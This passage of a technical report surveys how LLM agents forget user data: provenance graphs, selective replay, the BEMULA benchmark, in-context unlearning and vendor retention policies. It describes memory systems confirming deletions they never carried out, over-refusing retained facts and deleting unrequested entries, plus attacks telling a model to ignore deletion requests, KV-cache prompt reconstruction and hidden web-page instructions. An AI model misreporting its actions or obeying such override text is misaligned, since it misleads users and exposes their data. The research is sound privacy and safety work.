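This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the graph. The system that deleted by similarity also put all past messages into every context, so its replies had more chances to repeat facts. A fairer test would run DeLLM with and without the graph. In the test conversations, users mostly stated facts and the assistant gave short replies, so there were probably few long chains of taint.

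Selecting messages for the context can lower accuracy. In the test with longer conversations, gpt-4.1-nano answered 79 percent of questions correctly with DeLLM and 84 percent with the whole conversation, since the five retrieved messages sometimes didn't include the answer. But on the TOFU facts it scored 89 percent with DeLLM and 68 percent with everything in its context. A long context can make a model less accurate, at least a small one, so an operator doesn't always have to give up accuracy to make deletion easier.

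### How much goes with each deletion

Ameur and colleagues give a formula for what the strict rule costs. Let *f* be the number of original messages behind a derived entry, including those that reached it through earlier summaries, and let *p* be the share of messages that users ask to delete. The entry survives only if all of its sources do, which has a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

If users delete 1 percent of messages, an entry with 4 sources has a 96 percent chance of surviving, while an entry with 100 sources has a 37 percent chance.

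The test used ten very long conversations. When the model summarised whole sessions and also received earlier summaries, each derived entry had about 180 sources on average, and deleting 1 percent of the messages removed 73 percent of the derived entries. When the model extracted facts from four messages at a time, without seeing earlier summaries, the same deletions removed 3.8 percent. The extracted facts were also more useful. Before any deletion, the agent scored 31.8 with them and 27.8 with the session summaries on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

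These results come from models with at most 7 billion weights, and a larger model might lose less when it summarises a long session. Still, the results broadly agree with Ohrimenko's. An operator who expects deletion requests should have the agent write its memories from small contexts.

An operator can also rebuild the summaries that a deletion removed. After deleting 1 percent of the messages, Ameur and colleagues had the model summarise the affected sessions again from the remaining messages and summaries. The deletion had lowered the score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rebuilding raised it to 27.9. The model had to redo 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one processor. With the four-message windows, the operator would need only 57 short calls to the model.

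Rebuilding doesn't always go so well. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026; not the team behind LMLMs) built a system that takes every derived copy out of use, then restores only those it can rebuild and check. After deletions, it restored 22 percent of the candidates on a set of tool-using tasks and 5 percent on a set of long-running ones. Attempting every possible repair hardly helped, because many of the copies needed the deleted text as input. If one message in a twenty-message session is deleted, a model can rewrite the session's summary from the other nineteen. If a copy's only source is deleted, the model has nothing to rebuild it from, so a low restoration rate is the right result in such cases.

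All of this requires the operator to keep a complete record of sources from the start. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a system that condenses its memories without such a record destroys the information needed to trace what else to delete. In the experiments by Saleh and colleagues, removing every summary that listed the deleted message as a source left no leaks, but their software had a complete record of sources. In a real system, a tool that reads the memory directly could leave a gap in that record.

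### Copies outside the graph

A provenance graph covers the texts that the memory system manages, but not what the database leaves on disk. Many databases mark a deleted row as free space and overwrite it only later, some search indexes hide a deleted embedding without erasing it, and backups made before the deletion still contain the record. Ameur and colleagues read the code of the memory software mem0 and found that it saves the old text of a deleted entry in its history table.

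In one test, an attacker had a copy of all the files and the system's current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each entry with its own key, and destroying that key on request, makes any data left on disk from that entry unreadable. But 67 secrets were still recoverable, because the summaries had their own keys, which were not destroyed.

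The proposed solution, Linera, encodes the graph in the keys. The system computes the key for a derived entry from the keys of everything that was in the model's context, plus a value specific to that entry. If the operator destroys the key for Maria's message, nobody can compute the key for the profile that the assistant wrote from it, or for anything written from the profile. The operator doesn't have to find these entries, and copies in old backups become unreadable too. When the system recorded everything in the context as a source, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

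Linera doesn't protect against copies made outside the encrypted store before the deletion request. It also leaves the graph unencrypted, so an attacker can still see that a message was deleted and how many entries came from it.

The KV cache needs separate treatment because it belongs to the software that runs the model, not to the memory. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) explains that the cache's contents correspond one by one to the input tokens, so whoever holds it may be able to reconstruct the text. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the results from a single layer of the model are enough to do this. The same paper describes an attack in which ordinary users can tell from the order in which a service answers requests whether theirs reused another person's cached text, and can use this to reconstruct that person's prompt. An operator who deletes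 an entry should therefore also discard every cached result that followed it.

### Replaying only what came after

So far, deletion has meant removing tainted text. That can't restore what the agent would have written without the secret, such as the missing entry about 12-month contracts in the supplier's playbook.

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) aim for the stricter standard in a session that is still running. At every step, the agent has the whole session so far in its context, so the taint rule applies to everything after the secret arrived.

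Write *R*ₜ for the agent's state after step *t*, including the conversation, its notes and plans, and the KV cache. Write *o*ₜ for the input that arrives at step *t*, such as a message or the result of a tool. Each state depends only on the previous state and the new input:

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

Suppose a session has *T* = 20 steps and Maria's address arrives at step *τ* = 15. The first 14 states are the same as they would have been without the address, since nothing about it had arrived yet. Yao and colleagues call this part the shared prefix. All the states from step 15 onwards may be different, because the agent computed each of them from one that included the address. To get the state that the session would have reached without it, the operator goes back to state 14 and repeats the rest with the address removed. The number of steps to repeat is

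*T* − *τ* + 1 = 20 − 15 + 1 = 6,

instead of 20. If the address had arrived at step 2, it would be 19.

In the worst case, no exact method can use fewer steps. State 14 is the last stored state that also belongs to the session without the address, and each run of the agent advances that session by one step. The procedure resembles SISA's return to a checkpoint, except that the order of events determines how far back to go.

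The KV cache is easy to roll back. A model's results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so the operator can cut off everything after step 14 and keep the rest. Cutting out only the address doesn't work, because the later results depend on it. In tests of this shortcut, the secret still leaked in 13 to 93 percent of sessions, depending on the tasks. The agent also acted less like one that had never had the secret than it did when the secret was left in place.

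The method, called *selective replay*, uses a provenance graph to find the step where the secret arrived. This matters most when no user saw it happen, such as when a detector flags hidden instructions in a web page an hour later. The system restores the last clean state and replays the later inputs without the secret. It reruns tools that only read information, or reuses their recorded results. It only simulates tools with outside effects, so that the agent doesn't, for example, pay the same bill twice.

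### What the experiments found

Yao and colleagues compared selective replay with other methods in 280 sessions using Llama 3.1 8B. In each session, the agent received a secret, used it in an answer and usually also included it in a summary or plan. The researchers then applied one of the methods and gave the agent a new task. They counted a leak if the secret appeared in the agent's answer, its instructions to a tool or a new memory entry.

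The table gives the range over three sets of tasks. The middle column measures how much the agent's choice and use of tools differed from those of an agent that went through the session without the secret, with zero meaning no difference.

| Method | Leakage | Difference in actions | Tokens to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the stored entry | 86–100% | 0.37 | 36 |
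| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the original text, keep derived copies | 39–94% | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the original text and all derived copies | 0% | 0.22 | 36 |
| Redact the exact string everywhere and rebuild | 0% | 0.39 | 220 |
| Rerun the whole session | 0% | 0 | 1,235 |
| Rerun it, reusing cached results | 0% | 0 | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the stored entry made no difference, which was almost inevitable because the session was still running and the secret was still in its context. If Maria deletes her address and starts a new conversation the next day, the assistant will have the address only if it is in a summary or some other stored copy, the situation Chen and colleagues tested. The result is a bigger problem for the proposal when agents run for weeks without a fresh start.

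A running session can also undo a deletion by writing the fact back into memory. Saleh and colleagues let agents write a deleted secret back after they had revealed it. With one model, the secret then came up again in 76 of 76 new sessions, up from 64, though two other models showed no consistent increase. It is therefore safer to end or repair the running session before deleting the entry.

After being told to forget a secret, the agent still revealed it in every session on all three sets of tasks when the researchers asked in six different ways, including asking what it had been told to forget. The instruction had looked partly successful, and it seemed to work perfectly on one set, but the tasks in that set never called for the secret.

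Deleting the original text and everything derived from it stopped the leaks. The agent still acted differently from one that had never received the secret, because it had also lost answers and plans it would have had without the secret. Replay removes this difference.

### Acting on a preference without stating it

The leak rates above count only secrets that the agent states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran another test. In it, users ruled out one of two nearly identical providers and later withdrew that preference, and the agent then had to pick a provider. An agent that had never received the preference picked the other provider 32 percent of the time.

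The agent avoided the excluded provider every time after the operator deleted the stored entry, told the agent to forget, or redacted the exact string and rebuilt. It avoided the provider 80 percent of the time when the operator removed the original text but kept the derived copies. After selective replay, the rate was back to 32 percent. None of the agents mentioned the preference, so they would all have passed a test that searched their output for it.

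This experiment measures the plumber problem from the start of the report. It covers only 30 preferences, each tested with the two providers in both orders, but the differences are large. Redaction did work, with a rate of 35 percent, once the researchers added the provider's name to the list of strings to remove. But an operator would rarely know in advance which words to list, since the agent had rephrased the preference in its own notes.

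### What replay saves, and what it needs

Selective replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for rerunning the whole session. Ordinary caching achieves most of that reduction without a provenance graph, bringing the count down to 202. The rest comes from reloading the text of later steps unrelated to the secret instead of having the model regenerate it. In the experiments, half of the later steps were designed to be unrelated, and the software had information on which ones. Yao and colleagues note that reusing text this way requires more information than a graph of contexts provides, and that the advantage over caching disappears when every later step depends on the secret.

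The evidence that replay is exact is strong but limited. With the same random choices, the replayed agent produced the same text as the agent without the secret in all 450 comparisons. But the proof requires several conditions that are easier for a laboratory to meet than for an operator.

Replaying a session without the secret requires a record of every input, and tools must return what they would have returned without the secret. A recorded list of plumbers near Alder Street can't be reused if the assistant never had the address, so it would have to run the search again. If the search results have changed since then, the replay will differ from what would have happened in the original session without the address. Yao and colleagues also exclude from their guarantee any later messages that Maria would have written differently.

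The agent must also not have done anything irreversible. If it has already emailed the address to a plumber, the operator can restore the agent to the state it would have been in without the address, but the plumber still has the email. The restored agent would have no record of sending it, which could cause problems if the plumber replies. An operator might reasonably keep a note that an email went out and accept that the deletion is then not exact.

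Finally, replay depends on logs that contain the data Maria wants to delete. After the replay, the operator has to remove the address from the logs and destroy the old states and snapshots from step 15 onwards. An operator who keeps no logs has less to protect but can't replay anything. For a household assistant, it may be better to keep contexts small, record the sources of each entry and delete slightly more than necessary.

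## Do today's memory systems forget when a user asks them to?

In most experiments so far, a researcher chose what to delete. A user is more likely to type "please forget where I live". The memory system then has to recognise the message as a deletion request, find every entry that contains the user's address, and remove those entries without losing anything else.

In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing memory systems forget information when a user asks them to. Their benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 long conversations between an invented user and an assistant, with 135 requests to forget something. No system fully satisfied more than 1.5 percent of the requests.

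### How BEMULA works

A language model wrote a profile of about 60 facts for each invented user, including their address, health and hobbies. Other programs, also run by language models, turned the profiles into conversations that average 738 turns over about 15 sessions. On average, a fact comes up 2.5 times before the user asks for it to be forgotten, so deleting one entry is often not enough.

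The requests are of six types.

| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A routine medical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| A conclusion that follows from other facts | 13 | How long the user has lived in their home, which they never said |
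| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| An outdated fact, to be replaced | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now only Italian |

A system that never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues made a control version of each conversation, with small talk in place of each request and the assistant's reply. Except for requests to replace a fact, a system gets credit for forgetting only if it can still give the fact after processing the control version.

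BEMULA has five sets of questions. The first checks whether the system can recall a fact when nobody has asked it to forget. The second repeats the question after a request to forget, and the right response is that the information isn't available. The third covers three facts per conversation that the user never asked to delete. The fourth checks whether the system can still learn a new fact of the same kind, such as a different degree course.

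The last set consists of five attacks. In three of them, the questioner asks for the fact in order to fill in a form, tells the model that it has full access to the user's records, or tells it to ignore earlier deletion requests. In the other two, the questioner asks whether a particular value is correct, or asks the model to work the fact out from its other notes.

A system passes a request only if it gets full credit on every question about that request and on all three questions about facts it should keep. A request about one fact has 11 questions in total. A system with an independent 90 percent chance of full credit on each question would pass only 31 percent of such requests.

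A system could delete exactly the right entries and still fail. For example, it gets credit for resisting an attack question only if the same attack succeeds on the control version, so a system whose model always refuses to answer one of the attacks would fail.

### What the systems did

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a set-up with no separate memory, which puts the whole conversation into the model's context. They ran each with up to three models, for a total of 19 combinations. Of 2,565 attempts to satisfy a request, 4 passed.

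The table shows three of the set-ups with two of the models. All figures are percentages.

| Model and set-up | Recalled without a request | Forgotten on request | Other facts kept | Attacks resisted | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, whole conversation | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0 |
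| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whole conversation | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |

The strict pass rule makes the results look worse than they are, but the scores in the other columns are poor too. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 got credit for 19 of the 224 questions about forgotten facts. At least 13 of those were about replacements, where a system gets credit for giving the new value, so Mem0 forgot at most 6 of the roughly 200 other facts. No system resisted more than 30.5 percent of the attacks on replaced facts, so replacement often left the old value in place as well.

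The highest score for forgetting, 53.6 percent, came from a set-up that deletes nothing and relies on the model to follow the user's instruction. The score therefore measures what the model answers rather than what the system stores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also applied the instruction much too broadly. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed to give a fact that should have remained, it replied that it didn't have the information.

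An instruction to forget is also easy to reverse. When GPT-5.6-Luna had the whole conversation in its context, it resisted only 9.7 percent of the attacks that told it to ignore earlier deletion requests. Mem0 resisted only 2.4 percent of milder attacks, in which someone simply asked for the fact to fill in a form.

LangMem did delete entries, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. It kept only 20 percent of the other facts. Over-deletion probably explains only part of that loss, because LangMem recalled just half of the tested facts even without a deletion request. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it recalled 92 percent without a deletion request and kept 74 percent of the other facts after one. The model determines what LangMem stores and removes, so switching models may lead to quite different deletions.

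### Why most requests don't delete anything

Most of these systems have no step that deletes a fact when a user asks. The simplest one saves every message, including deletion requests, and retrieves the five most similar to a question. If Maria writes "forget that I live at 14 Alder Street", the memory gains another copy of her address.

SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a request to forget can affect only the notes from the stretch it appears in. LightMem can merge and update entries, but only in a separate process that doesn't run during the conversation. A-MEM also can't delete notes, but it can rewrite old ones when a related new one arrives. This may be why it forgot 33.0 percent of the facts with GPT-5.6-Luna, more than any other memory system except LangMem.

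For each new message, Mem0 uses a model to extract facts, compare them with similar stored ones, and add, update or delete facts in memory. But the model rarely deleted facts, and when Mem0 failed to forget a fact, its answers usually stated it word for word.

LangMem can also delete during a conversation, although Xie and colleagues had to switch this feature on. It can remove only the notes it retrieves while processing the latest messages, so any other note with Maria's address stays. The system is more likely to miss a note as the memory grows. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem forgot 66.7 percent of the facts in the ten shortest conversations and 21.9 percent in the ten longest.

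These failures are weak evidence against the proposal to delete notes from an agent's memory. Xie and colleagues deliberately tested only requests made in conversation and never sent a delete command to a memory system. They also didn't have someone remove the right entries by hand, which would have shown how well each system forgets once the entries are found and the highest pass rate the scoring allows. The experiments on provenance graphs suggest that forgetting can work much better when ordinary code does the deleting.

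BEMULA is much stronger evidence against relying on an assistant's claim that it has deleted something. Its scripted conversations include a reply confirming each deletion, but most of the systems then failed to carry it out. A user of such a system would have no reason to suspect the failure. A stronger model would probably understand requests better, but it still couldn't delete anything through a memory system that doesn't support deletion.

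The conversations are synthetic and all come from the same process. A model checked that every request clearly called for removal, even those that avoid words like "delete". Real users may be vaguer, which would make the task harder. But a product can have a dedicated deletion feature, which most of these systems lack, and that might make the task easier. The scoring seems reliable because a person who checked 100 of the grades agreed with 98.

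### Telling a model to forget

Some researchers have developed instructions to forget into a standalone method. It keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the context so that the model behaves as if it had never received some information. Because the information is not removed, a good result shows only that it was suppressed.

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes an early method for making a model forget facts in its weights by changing only its context. Its example is a model fine-tuned on customer records, one of which lists Alice's net worth and postcode with the score "positive". To unlearn her record, the operator puts it at the start of the context with a randomly changed score, such as "neutral", followed by several other records with their correct scores and then the question for the model. The wrong score makes the model less confident about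 Alice's real one, ideally as unsure as a model that never trained on her record. The correct records are included to keep the model from overcorrecting.

To measure forgetting, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on random parts of the data, so that some had trained on a given record and others hadn't. They then compared the losses on that record from two groups: the models that had trained on it, with the changed record in their context, and the models that had never trained on it. For a forget set *F*, the test computes

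Λ = product over *F* of *p*(loss | trained, then unlearned) / *p*(loss | never trained).

If the two distributions of losses are the same, Λ is always 1 and nobody can use the losses to tell the groups apart. On text classification and question answering, the method did about as well by this test as methods that change the weights, and sometimes better.

The test covers only models with the changed record in their context. Without that record, the fine-tuned model behaves as before. As with an output filter, the operator also has to keep a copy of Alice's data. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend the method for customers who can't change a model's weights, and as a temporary patch until a retrained version is ready. The method makes much less sense for an agent's notes, which the operator can delete.

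Another approach is to train the model to follow instructions to forget. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) did this with Llama 2 and Mistral models, which followed as many as 95 percent of the instructions while still answering 80 percent of unrelated questions. The models still produced the right answer in their middle layers and switched to a response that withheld it only at the last layer.

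The information to be ignored can also be in the conversation itself. In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ICF-Bench, from 2,000 conversations of this kind. Without changing the models, they measured how well each could disregard some of the information while still using the rest. Models that did well without distracting information struggled when it was present. Models that were better at remembering were not reliably better at ignoring, so improving memory alone may not help with forgetting.

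*Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses an instruction, but combines it with deletion, in agents that store their past actions and results in a memory file. The method deletes the entries about a place, a route or a whole environment, then adds an instruction that keeps the agent from acting on what it has supposedly forgotten. A small language model writes this instruction. The researchers trained it by having it write several candidates, testing them on the agent and rewarding the model for the ones that worked.

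In one experiment, agents collected treasure on a grid and had to forget one of the squares. Before unlearning, they crossed that square in 97 to 99 percent of test runs. Afterwards, they crossed it in 1 or 2 percent, about the same as agents that had never received information about the square. They still completed all their other tasks. When the researchers used the original request as the instruction, without the small model, the success rate for forgetting fell from about 98 percent to between 75 and 78 percent.

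These results are good for keeping an agent away from something, which isn't the same as making it forget. To act as if it has forgotten a whole grid, the agent has to perform worse on purpose, and its average steps per task rose from about 21 to about 59. Someone who tried to reconstruct the layout from the agent's movements did little better than with an agent that had never been there.

An instruction to avoid the forgotten information wouldn't work well for Maria's address. An assistant that had never received the address would sometimes recommend a plumber near Alder Street by chance, while one told to avoid the area would not. Maria might also want to give the assistant her address again. BEMULA counts a failure to learn similar facts as an error, but Ye and colleagues want to prevent the agent from picking up the forgotten information again. Their ablations change only how the system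 writes the instruction, so they don't show how much of the forgetting came from deleting the entries.

Instructions to forget may still be useful where there is nothing to delete, or until a deletion is complete. But they are a poor substitute for deletion when an agent's operator can edit its memory. Attacks by Xie and colleagues and repeated questioning by Yao and colleagues both recovered much of what models had been told to forget.

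### What users can delete themselves

Users of commercial assistants can delete some of the stored text through menus instead of asking in the chat. When Ohrimenko examined ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in August 2026, all three let users delete whole conversations. ChatGPT and Copilot users could also delete individual facts from a list of saved memories. Gemini users could delete single prompts, while ChatGPT users had to delete the entire conversation to remove a prompt.

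In ChatGPT, one deletion may not be enough. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, but it can also draw on details from past conversations, which it updates over time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history. OpenAI's measure of factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026. Better recall makes the assistant more useful, but it probably also makes a leftover copy of Maria's address more likely to come up again.

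To remove the address completely, Maria would have to follow a long list of instructions from OpenAI:

- Delete the saved memory and the conversation in which she first gave the address.
- Delete any other conversation that mentions it, including archived ones.
- Remove it from the memory summary.
- Delete any files in her library that contain it.
- Disconnect any app that gives ChatGPT access to it.

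Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* says that switching the feature off leaves existing memories in place. Maria therefore has to do by hand what a provenance graph does automatically, and she has no record of where the copies are. She could easily miss a conversation in which the assistant recommended plumbers near Alder Street.

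The deletion also takes time. OpenAI warns that changes can take a while to reach every part of the system, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The company may therefore still have a copy of the address after the assistant has stopped using it.

### Facts that came back

Ohrimenko's demonstrations show that a fact can reappear when a user removes only some of its copies. She shared a fact with ChatGPT and asked the assistant to forget it, but didn't use any of the deletion controls. The fact reappeared in the next exchange.

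In Copilot, she went further and had a sensitive fact removed from the saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but then referred to it again because the original message was still in the chat history. The deletion control had removed the saved memory, as designed, but it didn't cover the chat history.

The Gemini example involved no saved memory. The user told Gemini to rely only on what they had shared in the chat, then mentioned living in Paris and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. They then deleted the two exchanges that mentioned Paris by name, but the remaining replies still referred to the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that required a preferred city, Gemini named Paris.

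An unrelated source is unlikely, because the user was outside France at the time. Gemini's replies still contained copies derived from the deleted prompt.

These are single examples, so they don't show how often deleted facts come back. The Gemini conversation also continued after the deletion, with the other replies still in the context. Deleting the whole conversation and starting a new one would have removed those replies too. Ohrimenko reported the behaviour to the companies, which acknowledged her reports.

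She suggests that an assistant should list everything it is about to delete, including replies that depend on the original message, and ask the user to confirm. File managers do something similar. Maria could then catch a missing entry or keep something she didn't want deleted, such as the street address that LangMem removed. Confirmation would also provide some protection if the model can call a deletion tool, since hidden instructions in a web page might otherwise cause it to erase a user's memories.

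A confirmation list can cover only information still stored as text. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. If OpenAI trained a model on Maria's address before she deleted it, the model's weights might already contain part of it.

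## What if the fact is also in the weights or on the web?

Suppose Maria deletes every stored copy of her address. Her assistant can still give it out if the model's weights contain it or a search tool finds it on a web page. The assistant may then save its answer to memory, and it will have the address again even if the web page disappears.

A provenance graph offers little protection against this. It links the new entry to the conversation in which the assistant wrote it, but not to the message Maria deleted, because that message was no longer in any context.

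### Cleaning the memory and the weights together

A model that has unlearned a fact can get it back from a summary in memory, and a model whose memory no longer contains the fact can produce it from its weights and store it again. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *backflow*, and its method therefore removes the fact from both the weights and the memory.

The system starts with the memory. It keeps a provenance graph, a list of deleted entries that the search must skip, and a count of the entries that support each derived copy. When someone deletes an entry, the system lowers the counts of the copies made from it and removes any that have no support left.

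This deletes much less than Ohrimenko's strict rule, but it can leave the fact in memory. Suppose Maria's profile came from one message with her address and another about evening deliveries. If she deletes the first message, the profile stays because the second is still a valid source, and the address stays in it unless the system rewrites the profile. The paper is ambiguous about this case, since its formal definition requires removing every derived copy, but the software it describes keeps copies that also have other sources.

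The second step changes the weights. It trains the model to respond to questions about the forgotten material as a network with random weights would, giving almost every possible next token a similar probability. Ordinary training on the retain set protects the model's other knowledge. Wang and colleagues clean the memory first because text retrieved during this training could otherwise teach the model the fact again.

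Such heavy suppression can itself reveal a deletion, as in the MUSE results, because a model never trained on Maria's address would probably output a common street name.

The experiments used a medical model with 8 billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows the results for 100 forgotten questions from medical licensing exams. The last column gives the score on a test of whether the model trained on a given question, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

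| What was cleaned | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on other questions | Training detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both the weights and the memory worked best, but cleaning the weights accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. When the memory still held the forgotten material, accuracy was only 1.3 points higher, which is within the variation between runs. Strong backflow from memory should have produced a larger gap. The evidence that agents write forgotten facts back into memory comes from a single case study, so these results don't show how often that happens.

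It is also hard to say what accuracy a successful method should reach on the forgotten items. They are exam questions rather than patient records, and a medical model that had never trained on them could still answer many from general knowledge. By contrast, a model can't work out Maria's house number from knowing about other houses.

On another set of exam questions, rebuilding the memory from the retained entries, without changing the weights, lowered accuracy on forgotten questions to 72.0 percent, about the same as the full method's 71.3 percent. Deleting only the target entries left accuracy at 88.3 percent. The rebuilding result would support the deletion proposal, but the paper gives identical figures for the full method with 100 forgotten questions and with 1,000, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

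### Does memory restore what the weights have lost?

Invented facts avoid the problem with exam questions. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AUBench, from TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They started with two 8-billion-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, that had learned about all 200, and used gradient difference, its KL variant or NPO to make the models forget ten. They tested each model alone, with a Mem0 memory, with a search tool limited to a fixed set of local pages, and with both.

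The table shows Qwen3's scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the score for the forgotten authors, then the score for the retained ones. Before unlearning, the model scored 43.6 and 43.4 on its own.

| Method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
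| KL variant | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

The KL variant seems to forget the most when the model is used alone and the least in the full agent, where its score more than doubles. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to the deleted facts and that tests of a model alone can't predict what an agent will reveal.

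The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is doubtful. According to a figure caption in the paper, the memory and the search pages contain no record of the ten forgotten authors, but another passage describes a search collection with records on all 200 authors. If the caption is right, the memory had nothing about those ten to restore.

The scores could have risen for other reasons. The KL variant had badly damaged the model, cutting its score on retained authors from 43.4 to 19.1, and notes on other authors may have helped it write proper answers again. TOFU's answers are also similar enough that a wrong one can share many words with the right one. In an example from the paper, a response about a different author scored 16.9, slightly above the KL variant's average for the model alone.

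Search can't explain the rise either. With both memory and search available, the KL model used the search tool on only 0.5 percent of the questions about forgotten authors. Yet its score was 6.8 points higher than with memory alone. Just describing the tool in the context may have changed how the model wrote its answers.

Still, some real recovery is possible. In the same example, the model with memory correctly mentioned that the author's mother was a zoologist, which the model alone had left out. Either the memory contained a record of this author, or the added text helped the model retrieve something still in its weights. Deeb and Roger's experiments make the second explanation plausible.

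Search lowered scores on the retained authors about as much as on the forgotten ones, so the low scores in the search column aren't evidence of better forgetting. The average score for retained authors across both models and all three methods fell from 34.9 to 17.3 with search. After unlearning with gradient difference, Qwen3 with search returned an empty answer to 58 percent of the questions about forgotten authors.

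A fairer comparison would use an agent trained only on the other 190 authors, with the same memory and tools. The benchmark's design includes such a reference, but the main results compare the agents only with the original model, which had no memory or search.

### Looking the fact up again

The effect of tools is much clearer when the tools are known to contain the facts. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that planted secrets in chat histories) made models forget famous people, then gave them web search and a local database about those people. The table shows how much of the correct answers Qwen3-8B reproduced.

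| Version of the model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2 | 86.7 |
| After NPO | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| After NPO and training on tool use | – | 33.8 |

NPO halved the model's score when it worked alone but barely changed the score once the model could look things up. Chen and colleagues call the training in the last row *agentic tool unlearning*. The model makes four attempts at each question in a simulated environment with tools, and a second model grades each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely.

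On each attempt at a question about a forgotten person, the model earns 1 point for declining or giving an uninformative answer. It loses half a point for searching for the fact, even if the search fails, and 2 points for revealing the fact in its final answer. On other questions, it earns points for correct answers and loses them for unnecessary refusals. The training also includes 80 unrelated tasks, such as checking a calendar, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools.

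The training carried over when the researchers replaced several search tools with similar ones, lowering the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 64.0 to 46.7. But that model still used tools on more than half of the questions about forgotten people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage remains and that the training may not cover every tool a model later encounters.

Whether the recovery in the middle row is a failure of unlearning depends on what the operator promised. A model retrained without any data about a person would also search for that person and report what it found. Under the definition of exact unlearning, this behaviour is correct, and a model that avoids the search differs from a retrained one. Chen and colleagues accept that looking up a fact and citing the source isn't always a failure. Their method is for cases where the fact must not be disclosed and the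 company that releases the model can't control which tools others connect to it.

Maria's operator does control the tools. If a public directory lists her address, the operator could block searches for it or filter the results. Getting the directory to remove the listing would be better, because then other assistants and people couldn't find the address there either.

### When a chat becomes training data

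The address may also have reached the weights through Maria's own chats. The companies that run the main assistants may all train models on what their users write.

ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but this covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Temporary chats are exempt as long as they stay temporary, and business customers' data is excluded by default.

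OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions, including chats it has already de-identified and disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting Maria's chat from her account gives her some privacy, but it also removes the link OpenAI would need to find the chat later. If she wrote "I live at 14 Alder Street" in the chat, the text may still identify her.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, began asking consumers in 2025 whether it could train on their chats. Under *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps consenting users' data for up to five years and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. Anthropic won't use chats that users delete for future training. But according to its *How long do you store my data?*, the data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

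Google trains its generative models on Gemini chats when the Keep Activity setting is on. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some chats, which Google first disconnects from the user's account. Google keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

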